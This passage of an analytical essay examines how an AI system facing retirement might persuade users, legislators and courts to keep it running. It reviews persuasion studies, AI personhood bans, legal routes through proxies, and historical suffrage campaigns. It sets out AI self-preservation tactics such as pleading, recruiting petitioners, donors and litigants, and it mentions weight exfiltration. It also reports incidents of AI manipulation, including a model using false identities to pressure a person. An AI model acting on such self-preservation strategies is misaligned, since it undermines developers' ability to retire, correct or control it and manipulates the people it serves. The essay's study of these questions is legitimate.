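Evidence from the petition website Change.org shows how little a better text can achieve. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. In October 2023, the website gave the tool to all users in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers estimated the tool's effect by comparing how petitions changed across these countries.

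AI wrote more than half of the petitions from users who had access to the tool. The median petition grew by 54 words, from about 110, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from users with access to be better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may not have lowered the share, but it probably did not raise it much.

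Corpus and colleagues also studied people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards. The share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% for the first to 35.7% for the second. Second petitions tended to do worse even when the writer had no access to the tool for either one, so AI may explain only part of the fall.

One possible reason is suspicion. Change.org did not tell readers that AI might have written a petition, but some may have guessed from the style. The AI drafts may also have been polished but lacked substance, and their titles tended to be less specific. Or people who started petitions may have felt less ownership of those written by AI and so promoted them less. The data do not show which explanation is right.

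Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to do better than badly written ones. Afterwards, this relationship weakened or reversed. Good writing may once have been a sign that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on a petition. If anyone can produce it in minutes, it no longer shows this and is closer to what economists call cheap talk.

These results are compatible with AISI's experiment, in which a ten-minute conversation with AI nearly doubled the share of people who signed a petition. The AI there talked to potential signers, whereas on Change.org it only drafted the text, and someone still had to bring readers to it. The system facing retirement could draft a petition for every sympathetic user, but it would do better to get a few of them to describe in their own words what they would lose and send that to their friends.

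### When the speaker has something to gain

None of these studies tested an AI system arguing for its own interests. No experiment appears to have measured how well such a system persuades people who know it has a stake in the outcome. In the experiment on digital humans, GPT-4o argued for imaginary beings because researchers had told it to.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when a label disclosed the intent to persuade. The study compared a chat without a label, one with a plain AI label and one with a label adding that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the page with the label, and a shorter version stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

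A warning that the AI is politically biased comes closer to the case of a self-interested speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the other party. The strongest warning also included facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

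Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief firmly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34% to 22%. A milder warning about the other party reduced persuasion by 23%. Both warnings had significantly more effect than a general statement that AI systems can be biased, so participants seem to have cared about the direction of the bias.

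The strongest warning also made people write and argue more, while Tomaino's participants did less of both when they thought they were talking to a chatbot. People may leave an AI's arguments unchallenged because they don't think they are facing an opponent. An AI that argues for its own survival reveals that it has a stake in the outcome, and could lose this advantage.

Research on human speakers supports the same conclusion. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work going back to the 1950s on how a source's credibility affects persuasion, including evidence that people discount information from sources they consider politically motivated. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite experiments in which warning people that a message was meant to persuade them made it less effective. They also cite research on what marketing scholars call persuasion knowledge, which finds that people who recognise an attempt to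 influence them become more sceptical and think worse of the person making it.

If people discounted a self-interested plea by the same 28%, the plea would still have most of its effect. The rise in concern for digital humans, for example, would have been about nine points instead of 12.5. The real discount could be much larger, since survival is a more obvious motive than a slant in the training data. The discount also probably depends on whether engineers can check the claim. They can check a report that the replacement gives wrong answers, so the system's motive matters little there, but they cannot check a claim that retirement would make the system suffer, which a system that felt nothing could also make.

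Self-interest does not always discredit a speaker. When a tenant asks a court not to evict her, the judge knows she has a stake in the decision but still wants to hear from her, because she knows best what losing her home would mean. An AI system could likewise claim to know its own situation best. But listeners would first have to believe that it has experiences to report, and most people doubt that current systems do.

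Researchers could give everyone the same case against retiring a model and tell some people that the model itself wrote it, others that a competitor's model wrote it, and others that a human user wrote it. Comparing how persuasive each group found the case would show how much persuasiveness an AI speaker loses by arguing for itself, or whether sympathy makes up for the loss.

### How one system's misconduct affects the others

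A system that has always been honest may still be distrusted because of what other systems have done. Psychologists call it moral spillover when people's moral attitudes towards one individual affect how they see others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this by having 684 Americans read about an assistant called Ezal, described to some as a human and to others as an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, Ezal followed standard procedure.

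When Ezal was an AI, participants who read about the misconduct showed less moral concern for AI systems in general than those who read the neutral story, averaging 3.65 against 4.28 on a seven-point scale. They also thought AI systems in general were more likely to behave immorally. When Ezal was human, concern for humans in general averaged 6.34 after the misconduct story and 6.59 after the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance.

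In an earlier experiment by Manoli and colleagues that used narrower groups, people treated humans and AI alike. One chatbot's misconduct reduced concern for chatbot assistants by 0.37 points, and one personal assistant's misconduct reduced concern for human personal assistants by 0.36. People therefore generalise about humans too when the group seems uniform enough, and the researchers think people see AI systems in general as such a group. Participants also know far more humans than AI systems, so one bad human should change their view of humanity less.

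Manoli and colleagues cite similar results about competence. In experiments on over 3,000 participants by Longoni and colleagues, an AI system's mistakes in running government welfare programmes affected people's opinions of other AI systems more than a human's mistakes affected their opinions of other humans.

Reputational spillover between AI systems makes credibility a poorer substitute for property. A competitor's model can damage a system's reputation, and the system's good behaviour partly benefits others that did nothing to earn it. Each developer therefore has less reason to spend money on making its system honest than if people judged every system separately.

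Good impressions can spread too. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviews studies in which friendly contact with one robot improved people's attitudes towards robots in general. But in another study, contact made people who already disliked robots more negative about them. The review also mentions evidence that people see a mistreated robot that fights back as more abusive than a mistreated human who does the same. An AI system that protested its treatment might face the same double standard.

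AISI has reported that during its 2026 testing, a model used false identities to pressure a real person. People who hear about such behaviour have some reason to be wary of other AI systems that ask for help, especially systems built in similar ways.

Many Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More were worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

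In the Quinnipiac poll, taken after warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This is weak evidence against a strong spillover from recent events, since people could have become more afraid of AI agents without expecting to meet one in daily life. Five years of Sentience Institute surveys show a decline in concern for AI welfare, but they don't establish whether misconduct by AI systems caused it.

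Distrust of AI companies could weaken or strengthen a model's plea to stay in service. Some listeners would suspect that the plea was the company's marketing. Others might side with the model because they dislike the company that wants to retire it, as some of GPT-4o's users sided with it against OpenAI.

People may also distrust AI in general but trust the assistant they use. Users largely continued to trust even the covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested. A bad reputation is therefore a greater obstacle for a system that needs most voters to support a new law than for one that needs help from a single engineer who has worked with it for a year.

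## What the law blocks and what people can do on an AI system's behalf

An AI system cannot sign a contract, give money to a campaign or file a lawsuit in its own name, but a person it has persuaded can do all of these things and rarely has to explain where the idea came from. The law therefore restricts AI systems, and the companies that run them, far more than it restricts people who act at an AI system's urging.

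### State laws against AI personhood

No US state treats AI systems as legal persons, and four have passed laws to prevent it. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four.

| State | Year | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Nobody may grant personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | 2023 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Courts, legislators and rule-making bodies may neither grant nor recognise legal personhood in AI |
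| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any machine |

Utah's law is the most thorough. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, so it denies AI systems the legal status of a company as well as a human being. The ban also applies to land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is two sentences long, and the second protects companies and other bodies that the state recognised before July 2022.

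The other two laws, in North Dakota and Tennessee, are weaker than they look because they are definitions of "person". A definition guides judges when they read existing statutes, but legislators could still pass a new statute that gave AI systems a particular right. North Dakota's bill began as a prohibition, but legislators amended it into a general definition (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). The bill passed by 85 votes to 5 in the House and 47 to 0 in the Senate (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *House Bill No. 1361*, 2023). Tennessee's law is summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

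AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that these laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. This would obstruct Lawson's legal path in these states, since it starts with small victories in court. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) is less convincing when it argues that every such law closes the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed.

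AI Frontiers counted 12 states where legislators had introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four laws AI Frontiers listed in September. Ohio's bill, which was still before a House committee in April 2026, would go further than any of the four. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything an AI system appeared to own would belong to the person responsible for it. Missouri and Wisconsin have considered similar bills. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many of the bills share nearly identical text and have met almost no organised opposition.

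Their sponsors have given different reasons. Liebman writes that Idaho Representative Tammy Nichols warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites chatbots that people had tried to run for public office. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent anyone from using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, believes that only humans are made in the image of God and has said that a donkey able to speak would still not be a human, so an AI system is unlikely to change his mind.

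The lopsided votes show that AI systems currently have few supporters in these legislatures. The votes are weaker evidence of what legislators would do if thousands of constituents wanted to protect their AI companions, because denying AI systems rights they don't have takes nothing away from anyone today.

The bans also leave room for protection that falls short of personhood. Animals are not legal persons in Utah, but the state can punish people who are cruel to them. A legislature could similarly require companies to give notice before they delete a model, and a state official could enforce that requirement. AI systems might even benefit from a lawsuit brought on behalf of animals. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, asked a court to find Utah's ban unconstitutional.

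### Why an AI system cannot sue

State bans do not settle who can sue under federal law. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a suit in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. It held that the animals could not sue because Congress had not authorised them to. But it saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from doing so, since corporations and ships can already sue in their own names. By the same reasoning, Congress could give AI systems standing. Until it does, they have to rely on people to sue.

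In a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary, a judge refused a request that a Mr. Brunell made on behalf of what he considered autonomous beings at OpenAI. To succeed, he would have had to show that these beings had free will, that their rights overrode OpenAI's right to control its own software, and that they could appoint him as their representative. The court explained that he would have lost even then, because he was not a lawyer and people generally cannot bring claims that belong to someone else.

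That last rule has exceptions. A "next friend" can sue on behalf of a child or someone too ill to appear in court. But a next friend asserts rights that the absent party already has, so this exception doesn't help an AI system that has none.

AI agents have also appeared to sue people. After Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026, gamblers on the prediction site Polymarket bet on when one of its agents would first sue a human. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) reports that something resembling such a lawsuit soon turned up. It notes that agents have no personhood and that their owners wrote their personas, in some cases to shock people. The betting also gave people a financial reason to file a lawsuit.

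Users can sue in their own names if a model's retirement harms them. A business that paid for a year of access might claim breach of contract if the company withdraws the model after six months. But the case would concern the business's own loss, and the court might consider a refund enough. Even this claim is difficult because chatbot companies' terms of service commonly let them discontinue a product.

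### Who could have a right to an AI system's speech

In the United States, an AI system's words might have constitutional protection even if the system itself has no rights. The question came up when a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the suit would restrict "the public's right to receive protected speech" (quoted in George Mason University, 2026), not that the chatbot had a right to speak. It compared the case to earlier suits over music, films and video games.

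American courts recognise a right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the addressees' own rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had any. A user might likewise claim a right to hear a chatbot's arguments, even if the chatbot has no rights of its own.

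Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida ruled on the argument in May 2025. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In a passage quoted by Legal Insurrection, a conservative legal blog, she wrote that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* that she also let the product liability claims proceed.

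This was one trial judge's decision on whether a case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any higher court reviewed it. Another court could decide that chatbot output is speech, and users or companies could then challenge a law that banned chatbots from talking about their own retirement.

If free speech law shielded a system from retraining, as Lawson suggests it might, it would protect the system from the government but not from its owner. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company that retrains its model to stop pleading does not violate it. Companies may even have speech rights of their own in how they build their models. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reports that Elon Musk's AI company told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act. If a court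 agreed, an order to preserve a model's personality could violate the company's right to free speech.

Schneier objects that companies treat AI output as protected speech when a state wants to regulate it, but as the machine's own act when it causes harm. In 2024, for example, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A company that argues its chatbot is independent may only be trying to avoid paying damages.

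### Rules on what chatbots may say

New York has banned chatbots from using some kinds of persuasion on users who may be children. *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026) describes a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026. It applies to users under 18 and to anyone whose age the company has not confirmed. A chatbot may not tell these users that it is alive or has human emotions, or claim a personal relationship with a child. It also may not ask unprompted emotional questions, encourage children to keep secrets from their parents, or use flattery designed to keep them talking.

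The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. A chatbot that told teenagers it was afraid of being shut down could therefore give the state grounds to do so, whether or not the fear was real. But a chatbot can still make that plea to an adult who has confirmed her age, and it could tell a child that thousands of people depend on it, as long as it didn't claim to feel anything.

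Europe's main rules are in the EU's AI Act, and they apply to adults too. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness by itself.

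An honest plea to stay in service would not violate Article 5. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues built probably wouldn't either, since slightly shifting someone's view of basic income is hard to describe as significant harm. The ban would fit a system that led an engineer to commit a crime by falsely claiming that its replacement had a safety fault. Even then, the company could dispute whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative if the model had learned it without anyone intending that. Companies that breach Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which gives them a strong reason to train manipulation out of their models.

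Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California has had a narrower rule since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Neither rule requires a chatbot to disclose what it stands to gain. In the labelling experiments, disclosing an intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive, while a plain AI label often made little difference. The law requires only the AI label, so the system facing retirement could comply by telling every user it is an AI, which they already know.

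### Donations and lobbying at an AI system's urging

US campaign-finance law limits political donations by any "person", a term that covers individuals and organisations such as companies, unions and committees. Suppose an AI system persuades a user to give $500 to a congressional candidate who wants to regulate the retirement of AI models. Legally, the user is the donor, and she is subject to the ordinary limit of $3,500 per candidate per election in 2025–26. The campaign reports her name, but she does not have to say that the system suggested the donation.

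The donation would be illegal if someone else secretly supplied the money, because nobody may contribute in another person's name. An AI company also could not give its users money to pass on to a candidate. If it instructed its chatbot to campaign for someone, regulators might treat the cost as the company's political spending. It is much less clear how they would treat a model that started campaigning unprompted.

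Lobbying law is similar. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to people whom a client pays to contact officials, so a user who writes to her senator without being paid does not have to register, even if a chatbot wrote every word. Federal law also doesn't require groups to report what they spend urging the public to write to officials, though some states do.

These laws let the public see who is paying for influence. An AI system that persuades users in conversation isn't paying anyone, so its influence doesn't have to be disclosed. A senator who got 5,000 letters about a model's retirement could not tell from public records whether the writers had come to the issue independently or had all heard the same plea from the model.

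### Companies that software can run

People can also put software in charge of an entity that has legal rights, such as a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC can own property, make contracts and sue. Its owners usually risk only what they have invested, and they can largely decide in a private agreement how to run it.

Wyoming adapted the limited liability company (LLC) to decentralised autonomous organisations in 2021. Such an organisation runs partly on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically when set conditions are met. Its members typically own digital tokens that give them votes. If they voted to pay a contractor, the program would release the money without a manager's signature. To become an LLC in Wyoming, the organisation must file articles, like any other company, and have a registered agent in the state. It dissolves if it approves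 no proposals and takes no action for a year.

The program in this arrangement follows rules people have written and does not have to be intelligent. Members could connect it to an AI model that chose what to buy. The company would own the purchases, and the members would own the company. An AI system could have a lot of practical control over such a company and still lose it as soon as the members voted to replace the software.

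Some legal scholars have looked for ways to run an LLC without members. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed that a person could set up an LLC, sign an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Under many LLC statutes, a company dissolves after a set period without members, often 90 days. Bayern suggested that two LLCs might avoid this by owning each other. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such an arrangement. Banks would be another obstacle, since they generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it.

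The bans on AI personhood may not stop an AI system from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. According to AI Frontiers, the four enacted laws don't address whether a non-person can run a company. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. Ohio's bill would address this gap by barring AI systems from managing companies.

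Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is instead considering a new legal entity that AI agents would run. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) call it an "artificial intelligence company" in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay heads Norm Ai, a firm working with the state on the proposal, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that such a company could sign contracts and be sued in its own name, within a supervised testing programme. It also points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

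According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, Nay argued in 2023 that several states did not clearly prohibit a company run entirely by an AI agent. They think prohibition would fail, and that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct visible and give injured people an entity to sue. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has said AI probably could not start an LLC under existing law because the process involves "human touches."

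The proposal, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is still a draft, dated 2 June 2026. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and legislators will probably not see it formally until 2027. Jenkins (2026), who writes about corporate law, notes that it is meant to help shield an AI company's owners from liability for what the agents do. He cites a law professor, Ann Lipton, who questions whether it would work, and asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet".

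His objection also shows that an AI company's owners would benefit most from the proposal, because they would keep its profits. The agent would get authority to spend money and make agreements, which is more than any chatbot has now. But as long as the owners could replace it, the agent would have no more job security than a hired manager, and it could not sue for wrongful dismissal.

### LaMDA, Truth Terminal and UFAIR

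People have already acted for AI systems in ways that the law leaves open. Blake Lemoine, who believed Google's LaMDA was sentient, told *Wired* in June 2022 that the model had asked him to find it a lawyer. He invited one to his house. By his account, LaMDA talked with the lawyer and chose to retain him, and the lawyer began filing documents on its behalf. Lemoine also said Google had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied.

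If Lemoine's account is right, LaMDA got him to look for a lawyer by talking to him. But it could not make a binding agreement to hire the lawyer, and no court recognised it as a client. Google still owned the model and decided who could talk to it. The company fired Lemoine in July 2022.

Truth Terminal did better financially. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, trained this bot and let it post on X, where it joked, talked about wanting to be free and asked for money. In the summer of 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked with it publicly and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant. That autumn an unknown person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT based on one of the bot's favourite jokes. The bot promoted it, people sent the bot some of the coins, and its holdings rose to more than a million dollars.

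The bot legally owned none of this. Ayrey controlled the digital wallet and could decide what the bot posted. Cryptocurrency made it easy to send money to something that could not open a bank account, but someone still had to hold the keys. The case is evidence that an AI persona can attract money. But Andreessen is a billionaire who was curious about the project, and people who bought GOAT mostly hoped to profit, so the case shows little about whether a chatbot could get an ordinary user to make a sacrifice.

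The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) has gone furthest in presenting AI systems as activists. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in 2025 with a ChatGPT persona called Maya. That August, the *Guardian* reported that the group grew out of conversations in which the AI seemed to encourage its creation and helped choose its name. UFAIR said it was led by three humans and seven AIs.

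Brakel notes that UFAIR has compared bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. An AI persona may well have helped write such arguments, but only UFAIR's human members can sign its legal documents or answer for it in court. The group also had no legal power over the models behind its AI members, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model they used in their conversations.

Each of the three systems depended on someone who was already interested in AI and willing to speak on its behalf. That person or the company kept legal control and could have ended the arrangement whatever the system said.

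### A petition, a donation and a lawsuit

Suppose the system facing retirement asks a devoted user to start a petition. Nothing in American law stops her if she is an adult, and the system can draft the text. An online petition does not bind the company, however many people sign it. The Constitution protects her right to petition her state legislature instead, but legislators do not have to act.

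The system then asks her to donate. It has no account, so the money must go to a person or an organisation. She could give it to a group like UFAIR, to a candidate within the legal limits, or to a trustee. Many states let people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, with a human who can go to court if the trustee misuses it. Some also allow trusts for other purposes on similar terms, so a trust might offer to pay for the system's computing. The company would still own the weights and could refuse.

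Finally, the system asks her to sue. She can't sue on the system's behalf, as Mr. Brunell discovered, and in Utah no state court could recognise it as a legal person. She can sue for herself if the company broke a promise to her, and the system can help her prepare the case. If she wins, she may get her subscription fee back, but a court would be reluctant to order the company to run an expensive product indefinitely when it could award her money instead.

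An employee with access to the weights could help the system much more directly by copying them to a computer outside the company, but she would probably be stealing trade secrets and could go to prison. Supporters can legally speak, organise and spend their own money on the system's behalf, but the system's survival depends on the company's property.

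## What groups without the vote have achieved by persuasion

Supporters of AI systems who cannot get what they want under existing law can try to change the law. Salon's *Afraid AI will overpower humanity?* cites the Haitian Revolution, the American abolitionist movement and the campaigns for women's suffrage as models for a movement to free AI systems. It also describes an imagined AI version of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became one of its most famous opponents.

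Frederick Douglass is a better precedent for persuasion than the Haitian Revolution, which enslaved people won by fighting. His speeches moved audiences, and in 1846 British supporters raised the money to buy his legal freedom. But he had to escape before he could speak in public, and his owner had no way to change what he wanted to say. Scholars disagree about what moved the people who held power to accept abolition and suffrage, so it is unclear whether these are good precedents.

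### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Poor voters were likely to tax the rich, so the rich had a reason to keep the vote to themselves and calm any unrest with money. But nobody could trust the payments to last, because revolution is possible only in some years, such as during a depression or after a lost war, and in quiet years the elite has no reason to keep paying. Once poor people have the vote, they can make the payments continue.

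Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose a poor person earns £50 a year, payments from the rich would add £30, and a successful revolution would bring £70 every year from then on. Democracy is better than revolution, since it brings £80 every year. An elite that keeps power pays the extra £30 only in years when revolution is possible. If the chance of such a year is q, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, the elite's offer in a dangerous year is worth a steady income of:

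80 − 0.95 × 30 × (1 − q)

This reaches £70 only if q is at least 65%. If dangerous years are rarer than that, the elite has to extend the vote. Frequent unrest therefore makes democracy less likely, because the poor can then believe the elite's promise of future payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it became a democracy. If revolution is never possible, the poor get neither votes nor money.

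Britain fits the model fairly well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But the model excludes persuasion, because everyone in it has aims that no argument can change.

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing attitudes towards women. They reason that values could matter more in this case because votes for women would do little to redistribute money from rich to poor. The suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst argued instead that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised". If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, appeals to fairness work best when the people in power have little to lose. That is discouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to vote, because systems that can copy themselves could outvote everyone else.

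### Voters who gained from a wider vote

Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) shows that existing voters might extend the vote to others without any threat, because doing so changes how politicians spend public money. In a simplified example, a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. Forty voters might switch sides, and a politician can offer each a favour worth £25. The same money would build a sewer worth £8 to everyone, but the favours win more votes.

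Now suppose the town gives the vote to 300 more men, of whom 120 might switch sides. The £1,000 must then be split among 160 people, so each favour is worth only £6.25, and the sewer becomes the better way to win votes. The 60 original voters who never got favours are each £8 better off. They were a majority of the old electorate, so they had good reason to support extending the vote.

British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and epidemics spread from poor districts to rich ones. Between 1790 and 1890, local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase paid for clean water, drains and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell after the 1832 Reform Act, which fits poorly with the theory that the vote was a way of promising money to the poor. Lizzeri and Persico consider the demand for public services compatible with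 fear of revolution as an explanation for reform. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* also explains the 1832 act by the aims of people already in power, arguing that the governing Whig party mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

In Lizzeri and Persico's model, people without the vote do not have to do anything to get it, although someone may have to explain to existing voters how they would benefit from extending it. The explanation works because old and new voters wanted the same things, such as clean water to protect them from cholera. An AI system does not need clean drinking water and might prefer a politician who promised cheap electricity for data centres, so giving it the vote could pull public spending away from what humans need.

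### Why men gave their wives property

Until about 1830, a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, make contracts or control her own earnings. Maine let wives own separate property in 1844, New York did so in 1848, and England passed its first such law in 1870. Only men elected the legislatures that passed these laws, decades before most women could vote.

Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, explain why men gave wives rights. A man loses power if his own wife gains rights, but he may benefit if other men's wives do, because his daughters will be among them. They also assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so wives with more say would educate their children better, and his own children would have better-educated people to marry. When education brought little reward, these benefits were too small to outweigh the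 loss of power. Industrialisation made education more valuable, until men did better by giving all wives rights.

The history is consistent with Doepke and Tertilt's model of why men were willing to grant women rights. The first American states to reform their laws tended to be more urban and to have more schooling for girls, and debates in both countries gradually shifted from the rights of men to the needs of children. Arguments about children may have persuaded legislators partly because they appealed to fathers. But the model focuses on men's motives, so it does not measure what women's own campaigns added.

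An AI system's devoted user is like the father. She cares about something that another party legally controls, and she loses little if that party is restricted. The company is like the husband, who loses power directly. The theory therefore suggests looking for support among users rather than owners. But nearly every legislator in the nineteenth century knew a father with daughters, while few people today have a comparable attachment to an AI system. A father might also want his daughter to be able to leave a bad husband, whereas a user who loves her AI companion may not want it to be able to leave her.

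### Parties in search of new voters

*Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) gives persuasion a larger role. About 44% of countries let women vote only after some men could. Teele argues that politicians in these countries supported women's suffrage when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for their party. Suffrage movements helped by showing what women wanted and by building organisations that could bring them to the polls. Teele's 2018 book, *Forging the Franchise*, develops this argument from the histories of the United States, France and the United Kingdom.

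This explains why politicians of all kinds extended the vote. In 32 countries that Teele examined, the head of state at the time was about equally likely to be on the left, centre or right. Conservatives in Chile expected support from Catholic women. In 1918 British women had to be older and wealthier than men to vote, which reassured conservatives who feared new voters would favour their opponents.

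Suffragists also had to persuade ordinary voters. In New York City, their work in individual precincts reversed the result of a referendum in two years, according to Teele. The worldwide effect of suffrage movements is harder to measure because nobody has good data on their size over time. Turkey gave women the vote without a mass movement, and in 28% of countries a colonial or occupying power imposed women's suffrage.

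A politician deciding whether to give AI systems the vote would also want to know which party they would support. But if a company could retrain its model after the law passed, it could change how every copy voted. The politician would in effect be giving votes to the company. AI systems could give a party useful information about their preferences only if their owners could no longer change those preferences.

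### Women's petitions against slavery

American women had a considerable effect on politics long before they could vote. Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, examined more than 8,500 antislavery petitions sent to Congress between 1833 and 1845. When women and men canvassed the same places with the same request, the women gathered at least 50% more signatures.

Carpenter and Moore think women did better mainly because they were more persuasive and built networks with other women. Their evidence comes mostly from diaries and other personal records. Canvassers went door to door, answered objections and were patient with doubters. To get a woman's signature, they often had to win over her husband or father too. Many people associated party politics with corruption and self-interest, so women's exclusion from it gave them moral authority.

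Few of these women were rich or well connected. The Harvard Gazette's *Foreshadowing feminism* (2014) reports that they came disproportionately from the middle and lower ranks of society. Charlotte Woodward, who later earned a little money sewing gloves at home, started collecting signatures when she was about 11.

In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule" that set aside antislavery petitions. The rule angered women, who circulated many more. A company that retrains its model to stop pleading silences it more effectively, because the retraining also removes the model's disposition to protest.

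The petitions show that people without votes can recruit large numbers of others, but collecting signatures did not guarantee a change in the law. Slavery in the United States ended only with a civil war. Women had also petitioned against the removal of the Cherokee from their ancestral lands, but the government went ahead with it. Advocates who cite abolition and suffrage are choosing causes that eventually won, which makes persuasion look more reliable than it was.

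Canvassing had a lasting effect on the canvassers. Among abolitionists who remained politically active after the Civil War, women were four times as likely as men to have canvassed for these petitions. Important signers of the 1848 Seneca Falls Declaration, which called for women's rights, had also been canvassers. Woodward was 18 when she signed it, 72 years before the Nineteenth Amendment was ratified. An AI system due to be retired in six months would have to leave others to finish a campaign that long.

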